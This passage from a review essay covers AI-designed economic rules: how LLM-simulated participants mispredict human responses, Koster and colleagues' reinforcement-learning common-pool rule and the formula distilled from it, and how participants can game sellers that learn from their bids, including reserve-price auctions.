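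A newer model also mispredicted how people respond to an intervention. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments that gave people accurate figures about public opinion on climate change. On an index of beliefs about what others think, real participants moved by 0.351 standard deviations and simulated participants by 0.065. Claude underestimated this effect, whereas GPT-4 had exaggerated effects in the survey archive, so shrinking every prediction is not a safe general correction.

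In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li (2026) used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries to measure how realistic simulated responses were and how accurately the same responses estimated treatment effects. Li found only a weak correlation between the two. Choosing the most realistic model or prompt could make the estimated effects less accurate. This weakens the case for the household simulation by Mi and colleagues. It closely matched recorded consumption, but that does not show whether it can predict how households would respond to a new tax.

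### Simulated players who learn faster than people

Language models also differ from people in how they play against others. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with records of 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were 15 programs with exploitable habits, such as usually choosing the move that beats the player's last one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the programs with fixed habits. These models also found the patterns much sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates.

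An AI system then searched for short programs that predict each player's next move. The program that best described people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. Gemini's tracked how often one move followed another, and GPT 5.1's was more detailed still. Programs written for people predicted the language models poorly, and vice versa.

If simulated participants work out a rule faster than people do, an AI designer trained on them may settle on rules that are too complicated for people to follow. More capable models may increase this risk. GPT-4 had earlier played a similar game worse than people did, so the models have gone from below human performance to above it without matching human behaviour in between.

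### When the simulated market changes the answer

The behaviour of simulated participants also depends on how the simulation lets them interact. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play four buyers and four sellers under five common sets of market rules, keeping their values and costs the same each time. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that they achieved.

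| Market rules | Average of four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed price and the market clears at once | 88.6% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Buyers and sellers arrive one by one and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

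A designer who tested these rules on Claude would choose the market with one-by-one arrivals, which ranks last in Gemini's results. Random pairs rank last with Claude but second with Gemini. The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show which ranking is closer to how people would behave. It does show that a model's good performance under one set of rules is a poor guide to its performance under another, a problem designers also face with data from people.

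### What would make a simulated result count as evidence

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to justify using simulated people. Many researchers show that a model matches people in one setting, then use it without human participants in a related one. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploring ideas but unable to rule out systematic errors in the new setting. The other way, statistical calibration, uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one.

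Suppose a model predicts that 1,000 people would give 7.2 coins on average under a new rule. Another 100 people then play under the rule and give 5.5 on average, although the model had predicted 7.0 for them. The model's prediction was 1.5 too high, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 is 5.7. This correction, called calibration, requires trying the new rule on people, so it reduces the number of participants a trial needs but does not replace the trial. The reduction may be small. In Batistoni and colleagues' Swedish trial, using the best model helped as much as adding up to 15 per cent more participants, and a simple regression on four questions about vaccines did almost as well.

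A designer must still choose which rules to test on people, and a model can help if it has passed the right tests. These should compare predicted and actual changes in behaviour between rules, since matching behaviour under one rule is weak evidence that a model will predict behaviour under another. The model should also beat simple alternatives, such as a forecast of no effect. Suppose a human trial finds that a rule raises contributions by 0.10 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, and a simulation passes if its error is reliably below a limit of 0.20. Shao and colleagues note that a forecast of no effect passes whenever the measured effect plus 1.645 standard errors is below the error limit. Here that sum is 0.18, so a pass doesn't show that the simulation responds to the rule. Of GPT-4's 58 passes in their reanalysis, 42 were in cases where a forecast of no effect would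 also have passed. The other 16 were better evidence, because an unresponsive simulation would have produced only one or two such passes.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tested how well GPT-4o could predict people's choices in games that nobody had played before. They gave the model instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning, and chose the mix that best fitted people's play in one small game. They then defined a family of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the simulated players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o without instructions, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole family. Instructions with no theory behind them, such as personality types, had sometimes fitted one game well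 and then failed on its variants.

This test covers only people's first move in a game, but a designer usually also needs to know what they do once they have learned the rules. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) suggests a useful measure for such tests, which is how much human data a conventional algorithm would need to predict as well as the LLM.

Even if a simulator is accurate on average, that does not validate the rule a designer chooses, because the designer selects rules for their high scores. Suppose 100 rules are all worth exactly 10, and a simulator scores them with independent errors whose standard deviation is 1. The top-scoring rule will score about 12.5 on average, and the extra 2.5 is all error. The more rules a designer searches, the more it tends to favour those that the simulator overrates.

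The chosen rule therefore needs its own trial against the best existing rule, with new participants and enough rounds for them to adapt. By Shao and colleagues' formula, a human comparison of two rules needs more than about 136 people per rule before any independent simulation can pass at a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and more than about 540 at 0.10. These numbers must be larger when people play in groups and affect one another. Such a trial is rarely possible for a national income tax, and without one, a simulated gain can only suggest what to try first on a small scale.

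## Turning a learned policy into rules people can understand

A neural network can do well as a rule in a trial with people even when nobody can explain its decisions to them. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained such a network, worked out what it was doing, and wrote a one-line formula to replace it. They then tested both with human players.

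### A pool that players can use up

The game starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round a rule divides the pool among four players, and each player decides how much of their share to return. Every unit returned adds 1.4 units to the pool, which holds at most 200 units and stays empty once it runs out. Players earn money for the units they keep. The game lasts up to 40 rounds, but the players don't know the number.

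(The preprint, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, gives a growth rate of 1.4 in a formula that already counts the original unit, which would make each returned unit worth 2.4. The published version has 0.4. A screenshot in the preprint confirms the lower rate: players return 42 units, and the pool then holds 58.8.)

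To keep the pool steady, players must return 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71 per cent. A group that does this with a full pool can keep about 57 units per round for as long as the game lasts.

In the screenshot, each player has received 50 units. The table shows what they would get in the next round if the rule divided the 58.8 units equally or in proportion to what each player returned.

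| Player | Returned | Next share if equal | Next share if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 39.2 |

Equal shares encourage free riding. Players 2 and 3 kept everything and still get as much as player 4. A returned unit adds 1.4 units to the pool, but the player who returned it gets only 0.35 units in the next round. If everyone then returns just enough to hold the pool steady, she keeps an extra 0.1 units per round, so she needs ten rounds to recover the unit she gave up.

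Proportional shares remove this problem, because a returned unit comes back to the same player as 1.4 units (unless the pool has reached its limit). But players 2 and 3 receive nothing, so they have nothing to return and will receive nothing in every later round. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. Typically several players fall into it early, which can leave one person with the whole pool and a strong incentive to sustain it.

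### What the network learned to do

Koster and colleagues trained behavioural clones on 537 earlier games, then trained a network to maximise the total units the clones kept. Unlike the network in Democratic AI, this one had a memory of earlier rounds. It also received the size of the pool as an input.

In Experiment 1, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. The mixed rule divided half the pool equally and half in proportion to returns.

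| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient of units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Network | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

(The article gives the last 55 per cent as a share of the games that lasted. That would not be a whole number of games, whereas 55 per cent of all 40 is exactly 22, so the table uses that reading.)

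Players under the network kept about 150 per cent more units than players under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The low inequality under the equal and mixed rules mostly reflects groups in which everyone earned little. The pool did not last significantly longer under the network than under the proportional rule, but more people stayed in the game.

Nobody could work out the network's policy from its weights, so Koster and colleagues studied its behaviour. The network's offers were more equal when the pool was fuller. To check whether the pool size caused this, they gave the network false figures for it in simulated games. According to their preprint, the network divided the pool much as the proportional rule would when the figure was a tenth of the true size, and more equally when the figure was too high.

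The network also excluded players briefly. A player who returned nothing typically received nothing for one to five rounds, then got a generous offer that let them start returning units again. Higher offers went with higher returns in the same round. Koster and colleagues interpret this as coaxing, but part of the link is automatic because players can't return more than they receive.

### One formula in place of the network

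From these observations, Koster and colleagues built a rule that mixes equal and proportional shares, with a weight *w* that depends on the pool:

player's share = *w* × pool/4 + (1 − *w*) × pool × (player's return / all returns)

*w* = (pool/200)^22

They chose the exponent by trying 101 values on the clones and picking the one under which the clones kept the most units. The formula therefore takes from the network only the idea that equality should depend on the size of the pool.

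An exponent of 22 makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who made half of all returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000002 | 0 | 50 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| 195 | 0.57 | 27.9 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

With lower exponents, players who had dropped out got offers while the pool was still small, but the offers were too small to bring them back into the economy. Players can return only whole units, so an offer below 1 cannot bring anyone back. Under the chosen formula, a player who returned nothing gets an offer of at least 1 only when the pool is above about 169.

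The formula has no explicit rule for exclusion or forgiveness, but it produces both. Suppose the pool is full and everyone receives 50. One player keeps all 50, and the other three return 36 each. The pool falls to 151.2, the weight on equal shares drops to 0.002, and the player who kept everything is offered about 0.08. If the others now return 44 each, the pool rises to 184.8 and her next offer is about 8. How long she stays excluded depends on how quickly the others refill the pool.

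### Three more experiments

Experiment 2 compared the formula, the network and the proportional rule, with about 40 groups under each. Players kept more units under the formula and the network than under the proportional rule. The formula and the network did not differ significantly, but with so few groups the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The formula produced less inequality than either alternative. The clones had predicted these results well, although their training data included no games played under the formula.

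Koster and colleagues then trained new clones on 990 games, including some played under the first network and the formula, and used the clones to train a second network. In Experiment 3, with 80 groups per rule, players kept somewhat more under this network than under the formula, but the formula again produced less inequality. The researchers had optimised both rules for total units kept, not explicitly for equality, but the formula's structure guarantees equal shares when the pool is full, while the network's does not. In simulations, adding a penalty for inequality to the network's objective made its results more equal but lowered the total.

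After playing in Experiments 2 and 3, participants rated their rule on eight statements, such as whether it was fair and whether they would like to play under it again. In Experiment 3 they rated the formula as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the network, and were keener to play under it again. A designer would therefore pick the formula based on these ratings but the network based on total earnings. However, each person rated only the rule they had just played under. The voters in Democratic AI had tried both rules before choosing between them, which measures preference more directly.

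The network's behaviour may partly explain its lower ratings. In the preprint's data, it sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the formula did not do. This may have helped the group, but it must have looked arbitrary to the excluded player.

Experiment 4 tested whether the network's success depended on players being new to it. Eighty groups played three games in a row under either the second network or the proportional rule. Players kept more under the network in every game, and the gap widened as earnings rose from the first game to the third under the network and fell under the proportional rule. Koster and colleagues did not include the formula in this experiment, so it can't show whether players' results under the formula would also improve with practice or players would learn to exploit it.

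### What the players were told

From Experiment 2 onwards, Koster and colleagues gave players a written description of their rule, presented as the strategy of a "manager" who hands out flowers from a field. They told players under the formula that the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when the field was full and would favour those who had returned the most when it was not. They told players under the network only that the manager aimed for all players to earn as much as possible, and they call this message "intentionally less informative".

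The comparison is therefore between a rule with an explanation and a rule without one. The explanation made it nearly inevitable that players would find the explained rule easier to understand. It could also have affected the fairness ratings, since people may judge the same offer more kindly when they know the reason for it. It could have affected earnings too, because a player who knows that a fuller pool brings more equal shares has a reason to help fill it. Players under the second network earned more even though they lacked this guidance.

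Two extra groups would help separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of how the pool is divided. One would play under the formula with only the vague message, and the other would play under the network with an honest summary, such as "it shares more equally when the field is full, and it may leave you out for a few rounds". If ratings of the formula fell sharply without its explanation, then much of its popularity came from the explanation. The original comparison is still informative for someone choosing a rule, because a rule has a real advantage if it can be explained accurately in two sentences.

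An explanation alone does not make a rule work. In Experiment 4, players under the proportional rule read that the field could last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent, and their earnings still fell from game to game. (The same instructions pointed out that one player could earn more than the others by keeping more, which may not have helped.)

The description was also less exact than the formula. At 100 units, when the field is half full, the weight on equal shares is practically zero, and it passes one half only at about 194. A reader could easily suppose instead that a half-full field means half-equal sharing. A player who read the text that way would have misjudged what would happen at 150 units. A small table of pool sizes and offers would have been more accurate, though it would have taken longer to read.

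### Restricting the designer before training

Researchers can also make a rule easier to explain by limiting what the network can learn. In Democratic AI, Koster and colleagues gave the network no memory, so its rule for a given level of inequality fits on a two-dimensional chart. One axis shows what fraction of their coins the rich player gives, the other shows the same fraction for the poor players, and colours show the resulting shares. The restriction also protects privacy, because the network cannot keep a record of how a person behaved in earlier rounds.

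The chart shows the rule that people played under, so the explanation matches the system exactly. But the researchers must decide what to leave out before they know what matters. For example, a network without a memory could not have learned to exclude someone for exactly three rounds, even if that was the best rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this approach as curtailing the designer's power and suggest that the conflict between powerful and understandable systems may be fundamental.

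In the common-pool game, the conflict was mild. Koster and colleagues trained a version of their first network without a memory, and it was only "slightly less effective". The formula doesn't need a long memory either, since it uses only the current pool and the previous round's returns. But it would have been hard to know in advance that these two inputs were enough, and training a less restricted network and then studying it was a way to find out.

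In Democratic AI, participants rated the network's rule as more "transparent and predictable" than equal division, even though equal division is simpler. They had to infer the rules from their payouts, and they may have been rating whether those payouts made sense to them. If so, a high rating doesn't show that they could state the rule or predict its next decision. Asking them to predict the next payout would test that directly.

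### When a simple rule cannot replace the network

Distillation means training a simpler model to reproduce the decisions of a complicated one. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested it on a large scale, without human participants, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They turned networks that control simulated robots and play video games into about 40,000 simpler policies, such as decision trees and linear formulas. The simpler policies almost always matched the network on easy control tasks, but on average they did worse than it on the robots and video games. Some solved the game Pong, which takes 20 numbers to describe at any moment, but none solved Seaquest, which takes 180.

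The network in the common-pool game received only nine numbers per round: four offers, four returns and the size of the pool. That is one reason a single formula could replace it. A tax system or a hospital budget involves far more information, and the best available rule may be too complicated to state. However, simplifying a policy does not always make it perform worse. In one of the tasks Kohler and colleagues studied, landing a spacecraft, policies could become considerably simpler without scoring any lower.

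They also distinguish two kinds of readability, measured by the time a policy takes to compute one decision and by its total size. A large decision tree can be easy to follow for a single case but very hard to read in full. It might suit a participant who wants to know why she received 4.4 units, but not an auditor who must check the whole rule.

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) ran into the problem of complexity when they extended the common-pool game to larger populations in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*. In their simulation, everyone shares a local pool with their neighbours and also belongs to the neighbours' pools. Where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the researchers could replace the trained neural network with a weighted mixture of equal shares, proportional shares and payments to the person at the centre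 of the pool. The weights depended only on the neighbourhood's wealth, divided into 14 bands. Where some people had many more neighbours than others, the weights also had to depend on a person's number of connections, divided into four groups. An official could publish such a rule as a table, but few participants would be able to remember it.

This study used Koster and colleagues' idea as a training aid. Without help, the network did not sustain cooperation in any of eight training runs. It succeeded in seven of eight when it started by imitating simple rules, including one that combines equal and proportional shares in a mix that depends on the pool.

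A simple rule can also fit the records well and still be the wrong explanation. If all players return the same amount, equal and proportional shares give identical payouts, so the records can't show which rule is in use. But if one player stops contributing, that player still receives a payout under equal shares and gets nothing under proportional shares. Oin and colleagues had a similar problem in several of their wealthiest bands, where the two rules became hard to tell apart.

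Testing the simple version separately can catch such errors. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes cutting back a distilled tree branch by branch and checking at each step whether its decisions or performance change. For rules that govern people, the check has to include new participants, as in Experiments 2 and 3, because people may behave differently under a simpler rule and create situations that never came up under the network.

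The risk is greater when the network still makes the decisions and the simple model only explains them. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), a decision tree learns to imitate a system, and the explanations of the system's behaviour come from the tree. Suppose a network divides a common pool among players, and such a tree matches 97 out of every 100 of its decisions. If players usually cooperate, the other three could be the only decisions in which the network excludes someone, and an explanation based on the tree would then omit exclusion. If the tree divided the pool instead, the explanation would be true, but a player who kept everything would face no penalty, and the pool might run out.

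## How participants can game a designer that learns from them

Someone who understands a rule may also work out how her own behaviour will change it. HCMD-zero revised its rule after every cycle of play, and sellers of online advertising revise their prices based on past bids. A participant's choice then affects both her current payoff and the later rules, so she can gain by acting against her immediate interest.

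Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 in each of two periods, and the seller charges 6 in the first. If she buys, the seller concludes that she would pay more and raises the price to 9. If she refuses, the seller lowers it to 4.

| Buyer's choice | Gain, period 1 | Gain, period 2 | Total gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys twice | 4 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Refuses once, then buys | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

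She does better by refusing, although 6 is a good price for her. A seller who ignored her first choice and charged 6 twice would have collected 12, so trying to learn from her costs the seller 8.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic case is a factory in a planned economy that holds back output because beating this year's target would raise next year's. The effect depends on the participant's patience. If the buyer values a gain in the second period at a fraction *d* of the same gain now, buying twice is worth 4 + *d* and refusing is worth 6*d*, so she refuses only if *d* is above 0.8.

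*Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) studies a seller who cannot commit to future prices. In its main model, the ratchet effect eliminates everything the seller could gain by basing prices on past purchases, even when a buyer's value in one period only weakly predicts her value in the next. The result has exceptions, such as when a high value now makes a high value later less likely.

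### Reserve prices learned from bids

A second-price auction with a reserve price is truthful if the reserve does not depend on the bidder's own bids. Sellers who run thousands of auctions a day usually estimate the best reserve from earlier bids, often made by the same bidders.

If a single bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and she bids truthfully, the seller's best reserve price is 1/2. If she always bids half her value, her bids range evenly from 0 to 1/2, and a seller who treats those bids as her true values sets the reserve at 1/4. She still wins whenever her value is above 1/2, but she pays half as much. Her average gain doubles from 1/8 to 1/4, and the seller's average revenue falls from 1/4 to 1/8. Only rivals would give her a reason not to bid even lower, because they would win some of the auctions in which she bid low.

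Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions*, proved that bidders who know how the seller sets the rules have this incentive even in Myerson's revenue-maximising auction. In the equilibrium they study, every bidder shades her bids and expects the same gain as in an auction with no reserve where the winner pays her own bid. They recommend going back to that simpler auction, or at least using one unchanging reserve for everybody. (All five worked at Criteo, a company that buys advertising space in such auctions.)

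*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies how much a single strategic buyer can cost a seller who learns from her behavior. Many advertising auctions have only one bidder because targeting is precise, and the reserve is then a take-it-or-leave-it price. Standard learning algorithms guarantee that the seller does nearly as well as with the best fixed price in hindsight, but Amin and colleagues point out that this guarantee is almost worthless here. If the buyer refuses everything above a tiny price, the algorithm learns that only tiny prices sell. That is correct given her refusals, so the best fixed price in hindsight is also tiny.

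They therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, and call the shortfall strategic regret. (This is the seller's loss, unlike the bidder's regret that RegretNet measures.) With values between 0 and 1, they proved that for every pricing algorithm there is some buyer who causes a shortfall of at least:

*T*ᵧ / 12

Here *T*ᵧ is the sum of the weights the buyer places on gains in each round. A fully patient buyer gives each of 1,000 rounds a weight of 1, so the shortfall can be at least 83. If her weights fall by 1 per cent per round, they add up to about 100 and the guaranteed shortfall is only about 8. A seller can therefore profit from learning only if buyers are less patient than the seller. This is plausible for an advertiser promoting a film that opens this week.

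One of their algorithms starts at a price of 1 and cuts it by a fixed percentage after every refusal. For 10,000 rounds, their formula sets the cut at about 1 per cent, so a buyer who refuses misses a round and gets only a slightly lower price. A buyer who values the item at 0.5 still refuses for a while after the price drops below 0.5. If the weight she gives to future rounds falls by 10 per cent per round, she starts buying at about 0.46, but if it falls by only 1 per cent, she waits until the price is about 0.25. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) later narrowed the gap between what algorithms can guarantee and the theoretical limit to a logarithmic factor.

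### What advertising auctions show

Reserve prices raise revenue in practice. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, report a substantial increase from a large field experiment. Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, report a 32 per cent increase for one publisher. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reports a 35 per cent increase compared with no reserve.

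Choi and Mela also found that advertisers raised their bids when the reserve went up, which is the opposite of hiding demand. They attribute this to campaigns needing to reach a minimum number of viewers, so an advertiser who starts losing auctions has to bid more. But the researchers set the reserves for the experiment, so bidding less would not have lowered them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how advertisers respond to a reserve, but not of how they respond to a seller who learns from their bids.

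There is less direct evidence of gaming. Amin and colleagues cite an earlier study of search advertising in which strategic bidding reduced the seller's revenue. *Strategic Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Auctions in Ad Exchange* (2025) reports that winning bids are often below the main cluster of bids, but winners in those auctions pay what they bid, so they have a reason to bid low whether or not the seller learns from their bids.

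Google ran a system that used each bidder's history to set that bidder's minimum price in ad auctions. A court filing by Texas and other states (2024) alleges that Google began predicting a separate minimum for each bidder in 2015 without telling advertisers. A trial exhibit from the US Justice Department illustrates the effect with two advertisers who face a publisher's minimum of $1. An average past bid of $3 leads to a minimum of $2, and an average of $2 leads to a minimum of $1.50. On these figures, an advertiser who cut its average bid from $3 to $2 could eventually save 50 cents on an ad for which it had no close rival, but advertisers who did not know about the system had no reason to try this.

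Secrecy thus kept the bids informative, but it also led to a lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025) reports that a court let 15 states take claims of deceptive practices to a jury. Separate minimum prices for each bidder may now become more common. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* reports that an order in the federal case against Google will let publishers set them.

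### Imitating someone who gets a better deal

A public authority that pays people to change their habits has a similar problem. It wants to pay only those who need persuading, so people can gain by seeming reluctant. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) study when this pretence is worthwhile. In earlier models, a person could declare a false type and the authority would believe it. Araldo and colleagues instead have the authority infer the type from past choices, so a pretender has to make the choices that the person she is imitating would make.

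Suppose Ada values a trip by bicycle £1 more than the same trip by car. Choices are partly random, so she cycles on 60 per cent of trips. The authority pays nothing to people like her and £1 per cycling trip to a reluctant type who cycles on 40 per cent. (For simplicity, the payment does not change these percentages.)

| What Ada does | Payment per cycling trip | Average gain per trip, compared with always driving |
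|---|---|---|
| Behaves honestly | £0 | £0.60 |
| Imitates the reluctant type, before the authority believes it | £0 | £0.40 |
| Imitates the reluctant type, after the authority believes it | £1 | £0.80 |
| Declares a false type, is believed at once and cycles as usual | £1 | £1.20 |

Imitation costs Ada 20p per trip from the start, and the higher payment comes only if the authority misjudges her. Araldo and colleagues prove that the gain from shifting the authority's judgement in round *t*, before subtracting the cost, is at most:

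*R* × √((*t* − 1) × *D* / 2)

*R* is the difference between what the imitator would gain under the highest payment and under the lowest, which is 0.4 × £1 = £0.40 for Ada. *D* measures how much one choice reveals about which type is acting. If the honest person picks the greener option with probability *p* and the imitator with probability *q*, then:

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

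When *p* and *q* vary with the payment, the bound uses the largest *D*. If *p* and *q* are 60 and 40 per cent, *D* is 0.081. The authority has seen *t* − 1 choices by round *t*, so the evidence an imitator can plant grows at most in proportion to *t* − 1. Its effect on the authority's judgement grows no faster than the square root of *t* − 1.

If *C* is the lowest cost of imitating in any round, imitation cannot pay in rounds where:

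*t* < 1 + (2/*D*) × (*C*/*R*)²

With *C* at £0.20, the right-hand side is 7.2, so Ada cannot profit on any of her first seven trips. After that, the inequality no longer rules out a profit, and in this example imitation eventually becomes profitable because £0.80 is more than £0.60. If *C* were larger than *R*, imitation would never be profitable, because the gain cannot exceed *R* even when the authority is completely fooled.

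Araldo and colleagues stress that the limit on the gain tightens as types become harder to tell apart, so an authority may benefit from being unsure of a participant's type. But similar types are also cheaper to imitate. If Ada could get the same £1 by imitating someone who cycles on half of all trips, *D* would fall to 0.020, her cost would halve to 10p, and the guarantee would cover only four trips.

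The result has several conditions:

- People choose according to a standard formula (the logit model), in which better options are more likely but never certain.
- An imitator picks one type and sticks to it. She may not, for example, drive until the authority pays her and then go back to cycling.
- The authority fixes its payments and its method of inferring types in advance, and announces the payment for each type.
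- One person's choices do not affect anyone else's.

The requirement that participants stick to one type matters most because it excludes the cleverest strategies. Araldo and colleagues defend it by arguing that people cannot plan so elaborately, but this argument is less convincing for companies or anyone who can plan with software.

They also simulated three types of traveller using data on real journeys in London, with payments of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 for the three types. Travellers lost more than they gained by imitating another type, but they would have gained from false declarations if the authority had believed them. However, the parameters, as the paper defines them, give the type that favours cars a stronger preference for cycling than the type that favours bicycles. This may be a printing error, but it makes the simulation less reliable than the theorem.

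### Playing for the training data

People may also change how they act because they know a system will learn from them, even when they get nothing in return. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants their answers would train an AI to make proposals.

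Across five experiments, these participants acted in ways that would teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who gave up some of their own money in pursuit of fair shares. The change in their behaviour persisted when they played again after hearing that their answers would no longer train anything. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that the team did not ask participants about their motives. They may just have followed an impulse to reject unfair offers, without thinking about how the AI would behave later.

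Either explanation is a problem for a designer that trains on human play, because the recorded behaviour differs from what people would do if nobody were learning from it. In HCMD-zero, a rich player who wanted a larger share could have stopped contributing whenever the rule paid her little, so that clones playing as rich players would learn to contribute only when the rule paid them well. Nothing suggests that rich players tried this. One person among 1,656 would have had almost no effect, though all the rich players acting together would have had a large one.

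Participants can distort the data without meaning to influence anything. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) analyses a seller who alternates at random between a normal price and a discount to measure demand. Suppose the price is 10 on half the days and 9 on the rest, and each day of waiting makes a purchase worth 10 per cent less to the buyer. Everyone who arrives on a full-price day and values the item between 10 and 14.5 then waits for the discount. They would all have bought at a constant price of 10, so the seller greatly overestimates how many customers that price would drive away.

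### Defences and their prices

The surest defence is to commit to rules that do not change in response to what people do. In the two-period example, a seller who commits to charging 6 in both periods collects 12 instead of 4. But if the buyer values the item at only 5, this seller never sells it, while the learning seller would have lowered the price to 4 and made a sale. An AI designer can train on simulated participants and then publish one fixed rule, as Zheng and colleagues did for their test with people. Participants then cannot influence the rule, but any mistakes the designer learned in simulation remain in it.

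Announcing a learning algorithm in advance is a weaker promise. Amin and colleagues' lower limit on the seller's loss applies to a seller who has announced the algorithm and will follow it. The buyer games the algorithm because she knows exactly how it will react.

Designers can instead limit how much any one person affects the rules. The buyer in the example gives up a gain of 4 by refusing, so refusing benefits her only if it lowers the next price by more than 4. If the seller sets the price from the average behaviour of 100 buyers, her refusal lowers it by about 0.05 instead of 5, so she buys. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) applies this idea to auctions using differential privacy, a set of mathematical techniques that limit how much a result can reveal about any one person. Its algorithms lose little revenue if no bidder takes part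 in a large fraction of the auctions, or if bidders are somewhat impatient. This guarantee does not cover markets dominated by one patient bidder, where a seller most needs the reserve price.

Competition between bidders also makes it safer for a seller to learn from their bids. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) models a seller of advertising space who does not know at first which of two kinds of space it is selling. If bidders compete and the two kinds differ enough in what bidders would pay, the seller can use a simple rule to infer the kind from past bids and then set the best reserve price for it. This rule earns nearly the most revenue possible, and much more than the best fixed reserve price, while bidders gain little by lying.

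Slow updating deters lying only if the buyer loses more by refusing good offers than it gains from lower prices later. Suppose the seller tests a price of 6 once, then charges 9 for three periods if the buyer accepts or 4 if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the good at 10 gains 4 + 3 = 7 by buying throughout and 18 by refusing once, so the delay makes gaming more attractive. If the seller instead tests the price for three periods, lowers it only after three refusals, and uses the result for one period, the buyer gains 13 by buying throughout and 6 by refusing the tests. Amin and colleagues' second algorithm similarly uses long test periods and keeps the price fixed between them. The seller loses revenue under this algorithm because it offers many prices that are clearly too high or too low.

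Using only aggregate data reduces an individual's influence the most, but it rules out personalised treatment. The travel authority would have to offer Ada and the reluctant cyclist the same payment, so it would either pay people who would have cycled anyway or give up on those who need persuading.

Averages also offer little protection against a group that acts together. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that repeated auctions let bidders respond to one another's past bids, which can lead to collusion. In simulations they describe, learning bidders settled on low bids more often when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest bid. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the pay-your-own-bid auctions more competitive.

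## How a designer can manipulate participants

A designer that learns how people respond to rules can use that knowledge against them. It cannot avoid influencing them, since every incentive changes behaviour. A cigarette tax and a fake countdown timer on a shopping site both change what people buy, but most people would call only the timer manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

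### Telling an incentive from manipulation

Manipulation is commonly defined as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that this definition is very strict, since someone being guilt-tripped can still deliberate. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds that the definition also covers harmless influences. For example, people often believe a trusted source without thinking it through, and the source has not manipulated them.

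Another answer is that manipulation exploits biases in judgement. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if told that 10 per cent die. A surgeon has to word the figure one way or the other, so some defenders of such "nudges" don't think it manipulative to choose the more persuasive wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

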